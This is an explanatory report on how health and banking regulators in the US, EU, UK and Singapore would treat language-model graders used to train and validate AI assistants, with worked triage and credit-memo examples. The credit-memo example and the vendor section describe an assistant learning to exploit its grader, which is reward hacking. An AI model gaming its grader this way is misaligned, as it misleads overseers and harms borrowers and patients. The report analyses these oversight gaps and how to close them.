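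The FDA's discussion paper may be the closest any health regulator has come to addressing graders directly. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, written by a consultant who advocates using such graders, reports that the FDA is asking the whole industry questions that the consultant put to the agency in October 2024. One was whether a language model other than the device's own could judge a secondary test set. The consultant proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the grader, with an acceptance rate above 95%, and that a second model check the first. In the consultant's example, experts label 1,000 reports to train a grader instead of labelling 10,000 themselves.

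That could save a great deal of work, but a grader could reach a 95% acceptance rate, or score well on any other measure of raw agreement, and still pass every rare but dangerous error. The FDA has not announced an answer. Its comment period closed on October 19, and it received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Separate draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI that produces information for FDA decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The FDA proposes a seven-step process for judging whether a model is credible for a particular use. The evidence required depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A grader would need strong evidence if it alone decided which patients in a drug trial had suffered a serious side effect. The draft does not cover drug discovery, or patient-facing chatbots that have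 no role in a drug decision.

### The European Union, the UK and the WHO

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exception for software that advises professionals. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent organization called a notified body must assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A triage assistant that might miss a heart attack could therefore be class III.

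The company must also carry out a clinical evaluation. EU guidance on medical software divides the evidence into three parts: whether the output relates to the patient's condition, whether the software processes its inputs accurately and reliably, and whether it produces clinically relevant results for its intended users. Agreement between a grader and clinicians could at most contribute to the second part.

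The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients. The Act does not mention model graders, but several of its duties could apply to their use:

- Providers must manage the quality of training and test data, including how they label it. A grader's scores could arguably count as labels.
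- Technical documentation must describe how the provider developed and tested the system.
- People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output.
- If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must address the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later training.

Such a system can change without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This resembles the US change control plan.

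The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its high-risk duties to start on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A separate proposal in December 2025 would apply most of the requirements to medical devices through device law instead of directly through the Act. Companies should check the EU's Official Journal for the dates and rules in force before relying on either proposal.

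The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has published joint principles on machine learning with the FDA and Health Canada. The 2021 principles call for test data that is independent of training data and for reference data based on the best available methods. They also emphasize how well the clinician and the AI perform together, which a test of written answers cannot measure. Further joint principles from 2023 cover change control plans.

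The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include chatbots that accept images, recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release. A company that relied on its own grader would not meet such a requirement. WHO guidance doesn't bind companies unless a government makes it law.

### Retraining a triage assistant

Suppose a company sells an authorized assistant that advises parents on whether a sick child needs urgent care. The company wants to retrain the assistant with a grader that scores replies against pediatricians' rubrics. The table shows how the main duties would apply at each step, assuming the AI Act's high-risk duties are in force.

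| Step | Possible role for the grader | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supplies the rewards | Quality-system records, data management and retraining methods | Data governance and technical documentation |
| Testing | Provides supporting evidence | Separate test data and a justified reference standard | Clinical evaluation and accuracy testing |
| Release | Screens versions before human approval | An authorized change plan or, for other significant changes, a new submission | Notified-body review of significant changes not assessed in advance |
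| Monitoring | Flags conversations for clinicians | Performance monitoring and adverse-event reports | Post-market surveillance and serious-incident reports |

During training, the company should keep the grader's version, instructions and rubrics with its development records. Since February 2026, US quality rules for medical devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires companies to validate software used in their quality systems in proportion to its risk. That requirement could arguably cover a grader used to decide which model versions move forward.

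Clinicians would decide how urgent each test case is without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose the change control plan requires the assistant to recognize at least 95% of emergencies. Retraining raises its average rubric score from 60% to 75%, but it recognizes only 93% of the emergencies the clinicians identified. If the company could not fix this, the plan would require it to keep the old version, even if the grader had agreed with clinicians on 90% of criteria before training.

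That 90% describes the grader before training. It doesn't show how many emergencies the retrained assistant misses or how parents use it. A parent might leave out the baby's age or stop reading before the instruction to call a doctor. The FDA asks companies whether testing on stored cases is enough or whether users need to interact with the device. For this product, a test with parents seems necessary.

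The company also has to decide who approves the update. If software installed a new version whenever the grader's score rose, the FDA would class the changes as automatic. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but it suggests setting clear limits on them and recommends discussing them with the agency first. Having a person approve each version would be easier to justify, provided that person sees the clinicians' results as well as the grader's scores.

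After release, the grader could search thousands of conversations for possible missed emergencies. Clinicians would also need to review a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

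## What financial regulators expect

Banks have long used statistical models to estimate which borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose. Regulators expect banks to check these models before relying on them, a practice called model risk management. No major financial regulator appears to have written rules specifically for language models that grade other models, and the main US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

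### The US framework and its 2026 replacement

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. It set expectations in three areas:

- **Development:** the bank builds each model for a stated purpose, tests it and documents its limits.
- **Validation:** people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval examine its design, monitor its performance and compare its output with real outcomes.
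- **Governance:** the board and senior managers set policies, assign responsibility and keep an inventory of models.

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version of the old guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the same three areas but gives banks more freedom. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They also say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigor rather than on how the bank organizes its risk staff.

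SR 26-2 is not binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

A footnote in the SR 26-2 model risk management guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should use their ordinary risk management to choose controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover, so the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are not exempt from oversight. The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

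On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that partly fills the gap SR 26-2 leaves on generative and agentic systems. The framework is mainly about these systems and calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

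The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations by June. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers, which Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes.

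### Is a grader a model?

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turned input data into quantitative estimates, and the inputs could be qualitative. That definition arguably covered a grader that reads a loan analysis and returns a score such as 7 out of 10. It less clearly covered a grader that only marks criteria as met or not met, although software turns those marks into a number.

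SR 26-2 covers "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. Most graders are generative language models, which a footnote excludes whether or not they meet this definition. The software that adds up the rubric points is probably outside the guidance too, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic.

It is less clear whether SR 26-2 covers a grader that predicts a score without writing any text. A bank could reasonably treat such a grader as non-generative AI, which the guidance covers. The guidance would then apply to the grader but not to the assistant it trained. The agencies have not addressed this case.

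A grader can also affect a model that SR 26-2 clearly covers. Suppose an assistant extracts an income figure from a borrower's accounts, and a conventional statistical model uses it to estimate the chance of default. SR 26-2 treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so validators of the default model would need to check the assistant's figures. If a grader had rewarded the assistant for extracting the wrong kind of income, the default estimate would be wrong too.

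### Can a grader validate the model it trained?

SR 26-2 keeps the 2011 guidance's idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by "objective experts". The agencies describe these experts as individuals with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get a model changed. A grader is not an individual and has no standing, so its verdicts alone would not qualify as effective challenge, regardless of who supplied the grader.

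The experts could still use a grader as a tool. The agencies list comparison with other models as one way to assess a model's design, and they do not prohibit using a model from the same supplier. They also allow outside parties to validate a vendor's product.

How much weight a grader's verdicts deserve is a matter of interpretation. The agencies warn about models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, because one problem could affect them all. That warning applies well to a grader and an assistant from the same model family. In the MedQADE study, graders usually passed answers from their own family more often than other graders did.

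Using a grader from another supplier would not be enough if that grader also provided the training rewards, because the assistant could have learned to exploit it. A bank should not use the training grader as a validation tool, though it should validate the grader itself.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets banks adjust how independent their checks are based on a system's consequences and how quickly it changes. That could justify a lighter review of an assistant that summarizes meetings, but it would be a weak argument for a lighter review of one that influences large loans.

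### The UK, the European Union and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines models broadly in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on May 17, 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. It covers methods with qualitative as well as quantitative outputs and does not exclude generative AI, so a grader that returns only "met" or "not met" could count as a model.

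SS1/23 sets out expectations rather than rules, but the PRA can take them into account when it supervises a bank. The PRA expects independent validation and a named senior manager who is accountable for model risk. If a bank uses a vendor's model, it should make sure the validation meets the bank's own standards and then monitor the model's results in its own business.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies two financial uses of AI as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The creditworthiness category exempts fraud detection. It generally wouldn't cover an assistant that analyzes loans to companies, but it could cover one that assesses a self-employed plumber.

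The high-risk duties, their timetable and the proposed delay are the same as for emergency triage software. Before lenders and insurers first use one of these systems, they must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act does not list training graders as a high-risk use, so a grader would matter mainly as part of how the provider developed and tested the system.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines for all the financial institutions it regulates. The proposal covers generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. They would have a 12-month transition period after the authority issues the final guidelines. The authority's guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect the authority's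 assessment of that institution's risk.

### Investment advice and research

US securities regulators mostly apply existing rules to generative AI. In June 2024, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerage firms, said in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. The notice creates no new duties, but the underlying rules are binding.

FINRA gives the example of a firm that uses generative AI to help supervise its staff, such as by reviewing their emails. It expects the firm's procedures to cover model risk management and the tool's accuracy. The same would seem to apply to a firm that used a grader to screen an AI assistant's messages to clients. The firm's supervisors would remain responsible for any misleading message that the grader passed.

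FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, describes practices firms could adopt, including logging prompts and outputs, recording model versions and having people review outputs. The logs and version records would help a firm find out whether a bad recommendation followed a change in the assistant or its grader.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no rule specifically for generative AI in investment advice. In 2023, it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology but withdrew it in June 2025. Investment advisers still owe clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must still act in retail customers' best interest when making recommendations. These duties affect what a rubric can safely reward. If a rubric gave points for recommending the firm's own funds, training would build a conflict of interest into the assistant.

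The SEC's Regulation AC also requires a human analyst to certify that a research report accurately reflects the analyst's personal views. A high grade from a language model cannot replace that certification, even if the model's grades closely match those of analysts in general.

### A bank trains a credit-memo assistant

Suppose a US bank with $50 billion in assets fine-tunes a language model to write credit memos for business loans. A credit memo analyzes a borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend. A general-purpose grader scores the drafts against a rubric that the bank's credit officers wrote. One criterion requires the memo to calculate the borrower's debt coverage and compare it with the bank's minimum of 1.25:

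debt coverage = cash available for debt payments / debt payments due

One borrower generated $12 million in cash last year and has $10 million in payments due, so its coverage is 1.2, below the minimum of 1.25. Its managers hope to save $3 million next year, and a draft that counts those savings as cash reports coverage of 1.5, above the minimum. The grader marks the criterion as met because the draft divides correctly and compares the result with 1.25. If this happened often, the assistant would learn in training to count savings that may never happen.

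The table shows what a careful bank would record for this project if it followed the OCC's framework and voluntarily applied the principles of SR 26-2. No US rule prescribes these records.

| Record | Contents | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafts memos for business loans; cannot approve loans or set terms | The executive accountable for the assistant |
| Training | Original model, past memos, rubric, grader version and instructions, saved checkpoints | Validators who did not build the assistant |
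| Grader | Agreement with credit officers on each criterion and false passes, before and during training | Validators and credit officers who did not write the rubric |
| Final test | Blind verdicts from credit officers on memos about new borrowers | Validators with the authority to delay release |
| Use | Corrections by staff, serious errors, updates and a plan for switching the assistant off | The accountable executive |

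Internal audit would check whether this process worked, without repeating the validation. A credit officer would still decide on each loan and should recalculate important figures from the borrower's accounts, because someone who read only the memo might have no reason to question its coverage figure of 1.5.

The bank also can't rely on loan losses to reveal the problem quickly. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, but defaults are rare and take time to occur. If 2% of loans normally default within a year and bad memos raised the rate to 3%, the bank would need about 3,800 loans made with the assistant and 3,800 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Credit officers could find the mistaken savings by reading a few dozen memos.

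Other laws still apply. For example, US fair-lending law may require a bank that refuses a business loan to give its main reasons, and a low grade on the memo would not be an adequate reason.

### If a vendor did the training

A bank that bought the assistant from a vendor would know less about how it works but would have much the same responsibility for it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but they describe validation of vendor products as an important part of managing model risk. Sound practice includes understanding how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how the model performs. Although SR 26-2 doesn't formally cover a generative assistant, a bank could sensibly apply the same approach to one.

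The bank should ask the vendor which grader supplied the rewards for this assistant, who wrote the rubric, and how many drafts from the final version passed the grader but failed expert review. It should also require notice before the vendor changes the model. If the vendor refused to identify the grader, the bank could still have its own credit officers mark a sample of memos. The bank needs that test anyway, because a vendor's results on other banks' loans may not apply to its own borrowers or lending standards.

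In September 2026, four US federal agencies also proposed a replacement for their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which covers banks' use of vendors. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated activities (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The proposal is open for comment until December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), and the 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish the replacement. Both versions are non-binding.

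The EU's AI Act instead divides the duties between a system's provider and its user. If the assistant assessed individual borrowers, the vendor would normally be the provider, with most of the duties for development and testing, and the bank would be the user. A bank that trained the assistant itself would have the duties of both. A bank that used a vendor's assistant could also take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying it or selling it under the bank's own name.

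Bank rules mainly concern how an institution uses a model, while medical device law mainly concerns the product and its intended use. No US bank regulator would approve a credit-memo assistant for every bank that bought it, so each bank would have to decide whether the assistant suited its own borrowers. The manufacturer of a triage device, by contrast, would need the FDA's authorization before selling it to any hospital. A vendor of financial AI can therefore train its model against a weak grader without a regulator examining the product before sale, which leaves customers to find the errors.
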